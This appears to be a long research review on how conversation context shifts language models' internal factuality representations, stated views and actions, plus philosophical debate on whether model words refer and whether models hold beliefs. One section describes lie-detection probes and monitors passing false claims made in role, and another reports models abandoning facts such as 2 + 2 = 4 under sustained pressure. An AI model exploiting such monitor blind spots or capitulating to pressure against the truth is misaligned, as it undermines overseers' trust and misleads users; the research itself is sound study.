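Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 0% is a complete reversal rather than confusion. The chakra result is also easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the "factual" answer on consciousness seems to be that the model has no experiences, which is disputed. The consciousness percentages would also fit a set of only 22 questions, where the fall from 86.4% to 36.4% would be 11 answers.

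Accuracy on general facts was nearly as high after the conversations as before, but accuracy on facts about the model fell. Accuracy on questions such as "Are you a large language model?" dropped by 27 points after a conversation in which the model had called itself a god. The subject of a conversation can therefore include more than the topic the user raised.

The stable margin for generic questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to read partly by how well the direction classified held-out generic questions after the conversations. This favoured layers where the direction stayed reliable. But the accuracy figures don't depend on that choice, and the results were similar across the later layers. They also tried a method that finds directions without labels, and those directions often failed even on generic questions after a conversation.

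### What the change depends on

Gemma hadn't written either of the replayed conversations, so the researchers also had it write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could. Its representations reversed in much the same way as in the replay, so the effect doesn't require Gemma to have written its own side of the conversation.

In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, Gemma's representations switched back and forth depending on which side it was arguing. Gradual persuasion can't easily explain this, because all the earlier arguments were still in the context at each switch.

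A single exchange can also undo much of the change. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers told the model that it had been under evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its replies. They then added a scripted answer in which the model criticises its earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the facts, though it didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, but accuracy on them remained at about 95%.

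When the user asked for a story and the model replied with one, the representations changed much less than they did in the conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model being tested, changed them somewhat more. The size of the effect seems to depend on whether the earlier text shows the model making the claim in its own voice or telling a story that contains it.

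The change was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Size itself could be the cause, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. The researchers couldn't run the same test on Qwen3 14B, because it got only 52% of the consciousness questions right to begin with.

Lampinen and colleagues think the results fit the idea that the model is playing a role, and don't treat them as evidence of a change in belief.

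### Whether the direction matters to the answer

These experiments don't show that the factuality direction influences the model's output. The researchers read it at the answer word, when the answer is already in the text, so they had no straightforward way to test its causal role. They acknowledge this and add that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. They also tested only a few conversations and concepts, and they haven't established how the change happens.

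They did run a steering experiment, but on a different direction, which they read just before the answer and used to predict whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "yes" when there was no conversation in the context, and it had much the same effect after the consciousness conversation. After the chakra conversation, it pushed Gemma towards "no". A developer who tests this kind of intervention on short prompts can't assume it will have the same effect late in a conversation.

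The same problem affects probes meant to detect lies. A monitor that flags non-factual answers would have passed false claims about chakras at the end of that conversation. It is less clear whether every probe would fail this way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) assigned three models, including Gemma 3 27B, to roles such as flat-earther and medieval physician, then tested eight existing probes on true and false answers given under the same role. Many probes did badly, and some ranked false answers above true ones. The probes often tracked something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether the answer follows instructions or is likely for the model to say.

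Their own probe did much better. Its training data included prompts that instruct the model to give the wrong answer, much like the opposite-day questions. In all three models, a true answer scored above a false one at least 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a probe can be trained to stay accurate when the model is assigned a role. But each test was a single question and answer, and the direction fitted with opposite-day prompts also passed its short test before failing in longer conversations.

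*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found little internal change when Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model readily took on the roles, but a truth probe scored false claims that the figure would have believed only slightly higher than false claims that the figure would have rejected.

The probes and models differed, so the two results don't directly conflict. Where the claims appeared probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Sturgeon and colleagues' main test put each claim in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues put the answer in the model's own reply, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored claims in the model's reply. The results may differ because the prompt told Llama openly which character to play, which is closer to the stories than to the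 chakra conversation. Nobody has yet tested this by giving one model both kinds of prompt and reading the same probe.

### Views before and after an activity

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, covered a wider range of activities but didn't look inside models. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do and then asked the question again. Each time, they measured its stated view, usually a choice between two opposing statements, and its action, meaning what it decided when given a practical task.

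There were four activities:

- Debate: two models from different companies start with opposing answers and argue for ten rounds.
- Persuasion: one model tries to change the other's mind over ten rounds, using a single technique such as facts or appeals to empathy.
- Reading: the model reads and summarises up to 80,000 words from a political text, such as *The Conservative Mind* or *Development as Freedom*.
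- Research: the model searches the web for material about such a text and writes a report.

The debate and persuasion tests used 30 safety queries (requests that a model might refuse) and 30 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, street artists plan a loud performance criticising surveillance but lack two of the permits they need. The reading and research tests used 51 political questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

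The next table shows how often three of the models changed. Grok 4 was tested only on reading and research, and the persuasion figures are for the technique of giving facts.

| Activity | GPT-5: views | GPT-5: actions | Claude 4 Sonnet: views | Claude 4 Sonnet: actions | Grok 4: views | Grok 4: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% | – | – |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% | – | – |
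| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

### What a 54.7% shift counts

GPT-5 chose a different statement after the debate than before it in 54.7% of cases. A switch from agreeing that the artists should perform to agreeing that they should not counts as one change. Geng and colleagues separately measured how far a model moved by asking for a number from 0 to 100. A model that starts at 80 and ends at 45 has moved 35 points towards the opposing side. GPT-5 moved 29.2 points on average.

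The figure also doesn't mean that a debate would change more than half of GPT-5's views. The researchers picked safety queries that one model accepted and the other refused, and dilemmas on which the two models took opposite sides. They kept 60 of the 600 dilemmas they generated, including 30 for the pair with GPT-5. This selection would have excluded basic facts on which the models agree. A model's answer is probably easier to change on questions that divide two leading models.

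Changing an answer isn't always a fault, since the other model gave reasons and the dilemmas were written to have no obviously correct answer. On the safety queries, Claude often refused and argued that the request might be harmful, so GPT-5 probably changed some of its answers from helping to refusing. The study measures how often answers changed, but not whether the arguments justified the changes.

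### Asking again with nothing added

Random sampling would have changed some answers even without a debate. A model that chooses the first statement 60% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. For a model that chooses it 95% of the time, the figure is 9.5%. The three-stage design has no condition in which a model answers the same question twice with nothing in between, so it can't separate these changes from the effect of the debate.

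*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much answers vary by chance. It had eight models judge three times whether replies in online arguments were persuasive. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement all three times in 89.8% of cases, but MiniMax-M2.5 in only 58.5%. If GPT-5 was about as steady as GPT-5.5, chance would explain only a small part of the 54.7%. But the questions GPT-5 answered were selected for disagreement, so its answers may have varied more by chance.

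For the political questions, the research condition can serve as a rough baseline for how much answers vary by chance. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated views after research, so its answers to those questions can't have varied much by chance. Grok 4 changed 10.8% after research and 27.2% after reading, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect of reading. Stated views also moved towards the politics of the text after reading, which random changes wouldn't do. The movement was larger for conservative texts, perhaps because the models started with few conservative positions. GPT-5, for example, started with the conservative position on only about a fifth of the questions.

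Geng and colleagues also tested whether a few relevant sentences were responsible for the changes. They used a similarity measure to find the sentences closest in meaning to each political question, and replaced up to 200 of them with a marker. On a small set of texts and questions, Grok 4's position had changed in 90% of cases after it read conservative texts, and still changed in 83% to 90% with the sentences hidden. With progressive texts, it changed in 53% to 83% of cases, depending on how many sentences they hid.

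The researchers conclude that the framing of the whole text matters more than specific information about the question. This is plausible because a long conservative book is also evidence about what kind of answer comes next. But a book can support a position on gun control without mentioning guns, for instance by arguing that governments should do less. The similarity measure could easily miss such passages, and the researchers accept that it is a crude guide to relevance.

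### Why views and actions moved by different amounts

After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated views more often than its actions, while Claude changed its actions more often. Geng and colleagues suggest that stated views reflect what a model represents about a claim, and that actions also depend on the demands of the task and on safety rules. They didn't measure representations, so this remains a hypothesis.

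Stated views and actions were also measured differently. For a stated view, the model had to pick one of two statements and wasn't allowed to hedge. For an action, it could write a detailed decision or use simulated tools, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side the result supported. In one task, the model had to approve or deny applicants at a border checkpoint. It denied entry to a French business traveller whose documents were missing, and GPT-5-mini counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But someone who favoured looser controls might also have denied entry because of the missing documents.

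If many of the actions were poor measures of a model's views, the share of actions that changed would depend less on the activity, and there are some signs of this. Grok 4 changed 23.3% of its actions after reading and 24.7% after research, although its stated views changed far more after reading. In the persuasion tests, the choice of technique made no detectable difference to actions. But the results aren't all noise, because actions changed more often as conversations went from two rounds to ten. Stated views changed mostly in the first few rounds.

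### Later models

No later study seems to have repeated the whole design on newer models, and the closest tests give very different figures. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), two or three models debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first.

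This doesn't show that newer models are harder to persuade. The questions weren't chosen to provoke disagreement, and without any instruction about tone, the models expressed strong agreement with most of the statements they responded to. The debates were also shorter, at four or five turns. A model in a two-member debate rarely expressed strong agreement with a partner who had just disagreed with it, but when it did, it switched its own choice in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the pairing.

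Qian also had Qwen3.8 and Inkling rate their own earlier position after either a partner's argument or filler of about the same length, to separate the effect of the argument from that of extra text. When both sides had been disagreeing, an argument usually lowered Qwen's rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree", while Inkling's hardly changed. Arguments can therefore weaken a model's stated support for a position without changing its answer, and counting only changed answers would miss this effect.

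Models' positions appear to shift more in conversations with users. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a judge model to label the position in every reply of 300 five-turn conversations with ten models. Only 31.5% of the conversations kept the same label throughout. Any change of label counted, including a move from neutral to a definite view, so this figure isn't comparable with a count of reversals. The most common changes were from neutral to agreement with the claim (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreement (63).

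Other researchers have started to include the missing baseline. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) has models reconsider their answers without hearing from anyone else, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares the effect of another model's message with the effect of working alone for the same amount of computation.

### What moves and what stays

The results on Gemma suggest that claims tied to the conversation change while most general knowledge stays fixed. Geng and colleagues asked only about contested matters, so their results can't confirm that general knowledge stays fixed. Their results do fit the finding that claims tied to the conversation change, since views changed most when the conversation was directly about the question and least when the model had only looked up material on a book. The context seems to change some relations and leave the rest of what the model has learned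 in place, as in the weekday experiments, where the usual order of the days survived alongside a new one.

The two studies together do not show that a debate changes what GPT-5 represents as true. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that representation changes like those they found might underlie the changes in stated views, but neither study measured both in a debate that one model tried to win. In the scripted argument about consciousness, Gemma's representations followed whichever side was speaking. A model that changes its answer after ten rounds may have accepted the other side's reasons, or it may be continuing a conversation in which its own character has started to concede, and counting changed answers does not distinguish between the two.

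How long a change lasts is also unclear, because Geng and colleagues asked their questions right after each activity. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation with an empty context should bring back the original pattern of answers. This is less certain in products with a memory feature, which carries text from one conversation into the next.

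## Whether a model's words refer

In the redefinition experiments, the prompt gave a word its new meaning, but a model can also make up a name and use it for something in particular. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had ever called him that.

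Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate question from whether the model itself does. The words in a photocopied biography of Shakespeare refer to him, even though the photocopier doesn't.

### Models as libraries

Lederman and Mahowald use the example to test a view they call bibliotechnism, which develops an idea of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Its words can therefore have only derivative meaning, inherited from words a person produced. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does every copy of it, even one a faulty photocopier makes by accident.

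Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying can't fully explain why their output has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that each word inherits its meaning from the training data, and that the whole sentence has a meaning because the model's output depends on whether its training text was intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. If a program that picked words at random from a pile of books happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think each word would have a meaning but the sentence would not, because the words would have come together by accident.

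"Marion Starlight" is a problem for this account because the name has no earlier use to inherit from. Lederman and Mahowald's second example is stronger. A model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to the parts before the model drew them. Current models do something similar whenever they name a new function in a program and then use that name.

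A bibliotechnist could look for the missing human contribution somewhere other than the training data. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- Feedback during post-training: people's ratings might connect a model's words to the world. But they expect that models without this training could also do the task well enough.
- The developers' intentions: a thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team built a model to score sentences and another built an identical one as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
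- The user's intentions: the user may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But if a random text generator had produced the same prompt by chance, they think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- The reader's intentions: words might mean whatever lets a reader learn the most from them. But if a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, this view would seem to count the croak as a meaningful word. Lederman and Mahowald still consider this the most promising option.

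These replies depend on judgements about unusual cases, and a bibliotechnist might not share those judgements. But three claims still can't all be true: that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, that introducing a name takes an intention, and that models have no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald suggest giving up the third. According to interpretationism, a system has intentions if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well enough. On that view, GPT-4 may have intended the name to refer to Robespierre, and the usual account of how people introduce names also applies to models. Lederman and Mahowald treat the example as some evidence that models have intentions, but they also have some sympathy for giving up the first claim and denying that the new name refers to anyone.

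That denial is more plausible in light of a detail that Lederman and Mahowald quote in an earlier version of the paper. GPT-4 said that the pamphlet defended the rights of the third estate (the commoners). The famous pamphlet on that subject was by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. If GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre, it made a mistake about him. But it never wrote "Robespierre", and it may have added one plausible detail after another without settling on anyone. The name might then refer to nobody, even though readers can easily think of a candidate.

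### Words and their histories

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that even a model's ordinary words refer. A model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple. It receives strings of symbols, and their arrangement doesn't determine what they stand for. Specialists disagree about how serious this problem is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

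Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply by comparing two cases. In the first, ants crossing a patch of sand leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. The trail doesn't mean anything, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that result.

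Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. He has only just heard of Peano, from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, so his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted that belief, Luke's message would be about Gödel and would be true.

This style of argument comes from Saul Kripke, who suggested that someone first attaches a name to a thing, in a kind of baptism, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones. Luke got "Peano" from the article, its author got it from other people, and the chain leads back to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen call this chain the word's natural history.

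Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of thing. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in rivers and taps seems exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets describe what they call "water" in the same way. But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that people there have used it for. Putnam also pointed out that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", partly because they defer to experts who can. Philosophers call this approach externalism, because facts outside a speaker's head help determine what their words refer to.

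If externalism is right, a model's words can refer to apples even if the model has no experience of them. Its training text consists of words people have used for particular things, and a model trained on Luke's article would get "Peano" from the same chain as Luke did. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They don't claim to settle this, but they think models' ordinary use of language counts in favour of their belonging.

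They also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!". Most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano, although he is as isolated from the world as a model is. But Izzy is a person with wishes and intentions, and our judgement about his words may depend on that, which makes the comparison less helpful.

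Koch (2025) develops the externalist argument in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, claiming that models can use names and words for kinds with their usual reference because training passes on the chains of use that link those words to their referents. Green (2025) replies in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that this strategy is needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names continue human chains. It argues that the model's outputs can still be true or false because of what the designers intended, a view close to the second option that Lederman and Mahowald rejected.

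### The case that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.

It follows that a model's outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their support for the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, and they naturally assume she means the sports equipment. What she said still seems false, so "bat" must have had the meaning she intended. They extend this argument to words that aren't ambiguous in any one dialect. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in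 Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which dialect she is using. Since any sound could have had a different meaning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that every use of a word needs an intention to connect it to a set of conventions.

They say an implicit intention is enough, and explain it as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. They don't require the speaker to think about conventions or even to be able to describe them. If Sita's thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat", she has the intention she needs.

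Their main reasons for the second premise concern how models work:

- The program cuts text into tokens that often don't match words, so it loses information about which units have meaning.
- The characters in "bat" always produce the same vector, whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- Training teaches a model only to predict tokens. The same design can also learn to predict protein structures, and nothing in the model marks its vectors as standing for words.

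The second reason is true only of a word's starting vector, since attention soon gives "bat" different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The first isn't decisive either, because listeners recover words from speech even though it doesn't reach the ear divided into words. The third is the most serious, because a system could distinguish the two kinds of bat without representing anything beyond patterns of text.

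### Borrowing a name

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also cite Kripke against the externalists. Kripke wrote that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. So even if reference passes from speaker to speaker, each new speaker must intend to defer to the previous one, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models can't have that intention.

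Mandelkern and Linzen partly anticipated this objection. They accept that reference may require an implicit intention to use words as one's community does, and they leave open whether models have this intention. But they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

The externalist's best answer is probably to accept the requirement and argue that models can meet it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition of an implicit intention requires only an internal representation that leads to the right behaviour. When David and Fomin replaced Gemma's internal state for one weekday with its state for another, the answer changed to match. This is evidence of the right sort of connection between state and behaviour, although it doesn't show that the state represents a day and not just the word for one. In the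 blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea adds that a description of neurons firing would leave out intentions too, yet people have them. So leaving intentions out of a description of tokens and vectors doesn't show that the model as a whole has none.

An externalist could also argue that the aardvark example shows only that a speaker can break the chain by deciding to use a name for something else. It doesn't show that the chain breaks when a speaker carries on using the name without such a decision. Kripke does require the speaker to intend to keep the name's reference, but the example alone doesn't establish that requirement.

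### Why meaningless text could still be useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain how people can learn so much from a model's outputs even if those outputs mean nothing. On their account, readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text and choose the interpretation that would tell them the most. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal", readers take "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be obviously false.

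They also reject the comparison with a photocopier. Suppose that people wrote exactly the same strings of words but spoke English*, a language with the same grammar in which the words mean quite different things. A model trained on their text would end up with the same weights and outputs, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that it doesn't respond to intelligibility. But speakers of English* would understand their own text, so the example changes what the text means without making it any less intelligible. An externalist would also expect this result, since people on Earth and Twin Earth can be in the same internal state while their words refer to different things.

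Other philosophers try to avoid the question of reference by explaining a word's meaning through its relations to other words. This seems most promising for a word like "and", whose meaning may consist in rules such as "from A and B, infer A". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. They hold that the pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B already express claims, so these relations alone can't supply meaning.

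### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026; preprint 2023) ask how a model's vectors could be about anything beyond text. They require that a state inside the model carry information about something in the world, and that it was selected because it carried that information. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts to survive. In the same way, they argue, training can give an internal state the function of tracking a fact. Their account also allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function.

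Text can satisfy the first condition because the people who write it deal with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only through other people's words, but they can still refer to it. Post-training that rewards factual accuracy is the clearest case of meeting the second condition. If people prefer true answers, training keeps the internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. This addresses Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about prediction, because a model can predict tokens by keeping track of what the text is about.

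Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text could by itself be enough for a model's words to refer in some areas. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers found directions in its vectors that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions of legal moves changed to match. General text doesn't follow fixed rules as Othello does, so this is weaker evidence about language models in ordinary use.

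They extend the argument to in-context learning. In one earlier experiment, the prompt paired colour words with numerical colour codes, and the model had to give the code for a new word such as "cyan". The right answer depends on what cyan looks like, so the prompt may set a task about the world. But selection is a looser idea here, because training changes the weights after the model gets something wrong, while nothing corrects the model's answer to a single prompt or keeps the states that worked.

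Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also implies that whether a model's states refer depends more on its history than on its behaviour. If the random numbers in an untrained model happened to match those of a trained one exactly, the two would produce the same text, but on this account only the trained model's states would refer to anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the link between a representation and its referent is the relevant kind of grounding, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that models' states have content that doesn't match human concepts.

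### Reference as a profile

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks these accounts are too simple because they mostly treat reference as a link between one expression and one thing. People can't look inside someone's head for a link between "Paris" and the city, so they judge that the person is referring to Paris from how they use the word, what they distinguish it from and how they respond to correction. Rhee therefore describes reference in terms of a profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences and social uses that together pick something out.

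A model lacks the memories and perceptions in a human profile, but training turns many of the relations between words into numerical relations. The context activates some of these relations and suppresses others, which helps a model tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language, without a humanlike understanding of what they refer to. On this approach, reference could also come in degrees, because a profile can be more or less complete.

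Rhee accepts the externalist's chains but adds an account of how a model selects among a word's uses. A chain can explain why "Paris" has two possible referents without explaining which one a model's answer is about.

### Which strawberry

None of these accounts covers the strawberry tablet, so the verdicts here are inferences from how they treat other cases. In this hypothetical case, the tablet is real, a user pastes the company's launch notice into a prompt, and the model replies "Strawberry has good parental controls". The public has used the word for the fruit for centuries. The company started a second, much shorter history of use when it named the tablet, and that use reached the user, and then the model, through the notice.

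Mandelkern and Linzen's argument suggests that "strawberry" in the reply refers to the tablet, because the model, like Luke, picked up the name from one short text. But the public's use of the word also helped to produce the reply, since the model learned the word from text about fruit. A causal account therefore needs a way to choose between these two histories. One test is whether changing the notice would have changed the reply to match. If a notice about a bicycle called strawberry would have led to a reply about brakes, the actual reply continues the notice's use of the word.

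If the model reads the notice and still replies "Strawberry is rich in vitamin C", it is harder to say what the word refers to. The reply could be a false statement about the tablet, like Luke's about Peano, or a true one about the fruit. If a person said it, we would ask which they meant. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave its reference indeterminate, and this looks like such a case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is also most convincing here, because the model's intention, if it had one, would settle what the word refers to.

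The externalist has a clearer answer about the case where GPT-5.6-terra was given a contract's clause about "Trademarks" without the definition. The model took the word from the clause, where the word already had the contract's meaning. So the model's answer was probably a false claim about the Trademarks in the contract, even though it hadn't been shown which names those were.

A bibliotechnist should find the reference of "strawberry" easier to explain than that of "Marion Starlight", because the model didn't coin "strawberry". In the earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald count the user's prompt as part of the text from which a model's words inherit their meaning, so "strawberry" in the reply can inherit its reference from the notice. The published version treats the prompt separately from the training data, which would make the reference to the tablet another case of novel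 reference. The earlier definition seems better here, since a photocopier can copy a page it has never scanned before.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument implies that "strawberry" in the reply continues neither the history of the word's use for the fruit nor that of its use for the tablet. The reader supplies the tablet as an ersatz meaning, because tablets have parental controls and fruit doesn't. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye may have left room for an exception. In discussing the word "tall", they say that the content of a model's output is indeterminate, assuming the output doesn't rely on the user's prompt. If a prompt can settle what counts as tall, it could presumably also settle whether the reply is about the fruit or the tablet.

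On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training could have selected a general ability to keep track of whatever a text introduces, though it can't have selected a state for tracking a tablet that didn't exist yet. The general ability could extend to the new tablet, much as a thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has recorded before. They cite evidence that models represent the things a text mentions and the relations between them. Under Rhee's approach, we would look at the rest of the conversation. A model that also infers that the strawberry needs charging, and accepts a correction about its screen size, has a better claim to be referring to the tablet than one that switches between talking about batteries and vitamins.

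Now suppose the user made up both the company and the tablet. The chain then leads back to the user's invention, and "strawberry" has a referent only in an invented setting, as "the king" does in a novel. The prompt could match the real notice word for word, and the model's internal processing could be identical too. If the externalists are right, no probe could detect whether the word referred to a real tablet.

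## Whether a model's stated views are beliefs

A model's words can refer to something without expressing a belief about it. An actor who says "Caesar is dead" on stage refers to Caesar, but the audience can't tell from the line what the actor believes. Models' stated views might be like the actor's line, since a loaded question, an assigned role or a ten-round debate can change those views. But people change their minds too, and they give up some beliefs much more easily than others. So one way to look for beliefs in models is to press them on claims that people would almost never give up.

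### Pressing models on 2 + 2 = 4

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) did this with sixteen models. They define a core belief as a commitment that many other beliefs depend on. The idea comes partly from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web. A belief near the edge, such as where a friend lives, can change without disturbing much else, but giving up one near the centre would force changes throughout. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly thought that certainties such as "I have hands" work like hinges, which have to stay fixed so that a door can move. In his view, people don't base these certainties on evidence, since they help to determine what counts as evidence.

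Certainty alone doesn't make a belief core. Someone can be certain that they had toast for breakfast even though almost nothing else they believe depends on it. Sokol and colleagues expect people to keep a core belief even when they can't answer an argument against it. For example, most people who can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 = 2 still think there is one.

The five claims in the test were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Each conversation began with the opposite claim, which the models rejected. The researchers then used social pressure, general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and demands for consistency. They never offered evidence about the claim itself.

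The researchers tested eight models in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. All eight models in the first group endorsed the false claims or suspended judgement, typically within three to eight turns. Some models in the second group resisted social pressure that had worked on the first, but the researchers eventually found a sequence that worked on every model.

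Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims didn't function as core beliefs under the tested conditions. On their reading, the models treated even arithmetic as a contested claim, defending it until they had no rebuttals left and then withdrawing it.

### What one reversal can establish

The researchers ran each sequence five times in fresh conversations and counted a claim as given up if the model withdrew it at least once. A single withdrawal proves that the model doesn't maintain the claim in all circumstances, but it gives no estimate of how often the model would withdraw it.

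The chance of at least one reversal can be much higher than the chance of a reversal on any single turn. For illustration, if each turn independently had a 3% chance of producing a reversal, the chance of at least one in five conversations of 20 turns each would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A model that reversed on 3% of turns and one that reversed on every turn would therefore usually both show at least one reversal. The researchers also kept changing their approach when a model resisted, which made a reversal more likely.

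Some of the reversals are also hard to interpret. A model counted as reversing if it either endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement, and a model that suspends judgement about arithmetic after a series of sceptical arguments may be suspending judgement about everything. In the conversation about the Moon landings that Sokol and colleagues describe, the model called it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim but didn't assert it, which doesn't clearly fit either category. Their descriptions are also inconsistent about whether conversations stopped at the first reversal or always ran for 20 turns. If they stopped, nobody knows whether the models would have returned to the truth soon afterwards.

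A core belief should be harder to dislodge than a peripheral one, but the study has no clearly peripheral claims for comparison. Sokol and colleagues point out that no model, when it reversed, kept the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. This follows from their definition of reversal, because a model that kept the claim would not have counted as reversing.

The study is good evidence that sustained pressure without evidence could make leading models of early 2026 withdraw very basic claims. Whether the models had believed those claims depends on what a belief is.

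### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

According to interpretationism, which came up in connection with "Marion Starlight", a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. Dependence on context then counts against a model having beliefs only if it makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. A model that changes its answer from "the shop is open" to "the shop is closed" after reading a closure notice is doing what we would expect of a believer.

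In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. They wrote 16 separate prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the answer was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

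If a model acts on a belief, a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should predict all 16 responses. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

log [p / (1 − p)] = α + β · log [z / (1 − z)]

where p is the probability that the model chooses to act, and α and β are numbers fitted for each prompt. If α = 1.39 and β = 2, for example, the model orders the kidney test half the time when z is 1/3, 80% of the time when z is 1/2 and 20% of the time when z is 1/5. The formula is deliberately simple, because a complicated enough formula could fit any behaviour.

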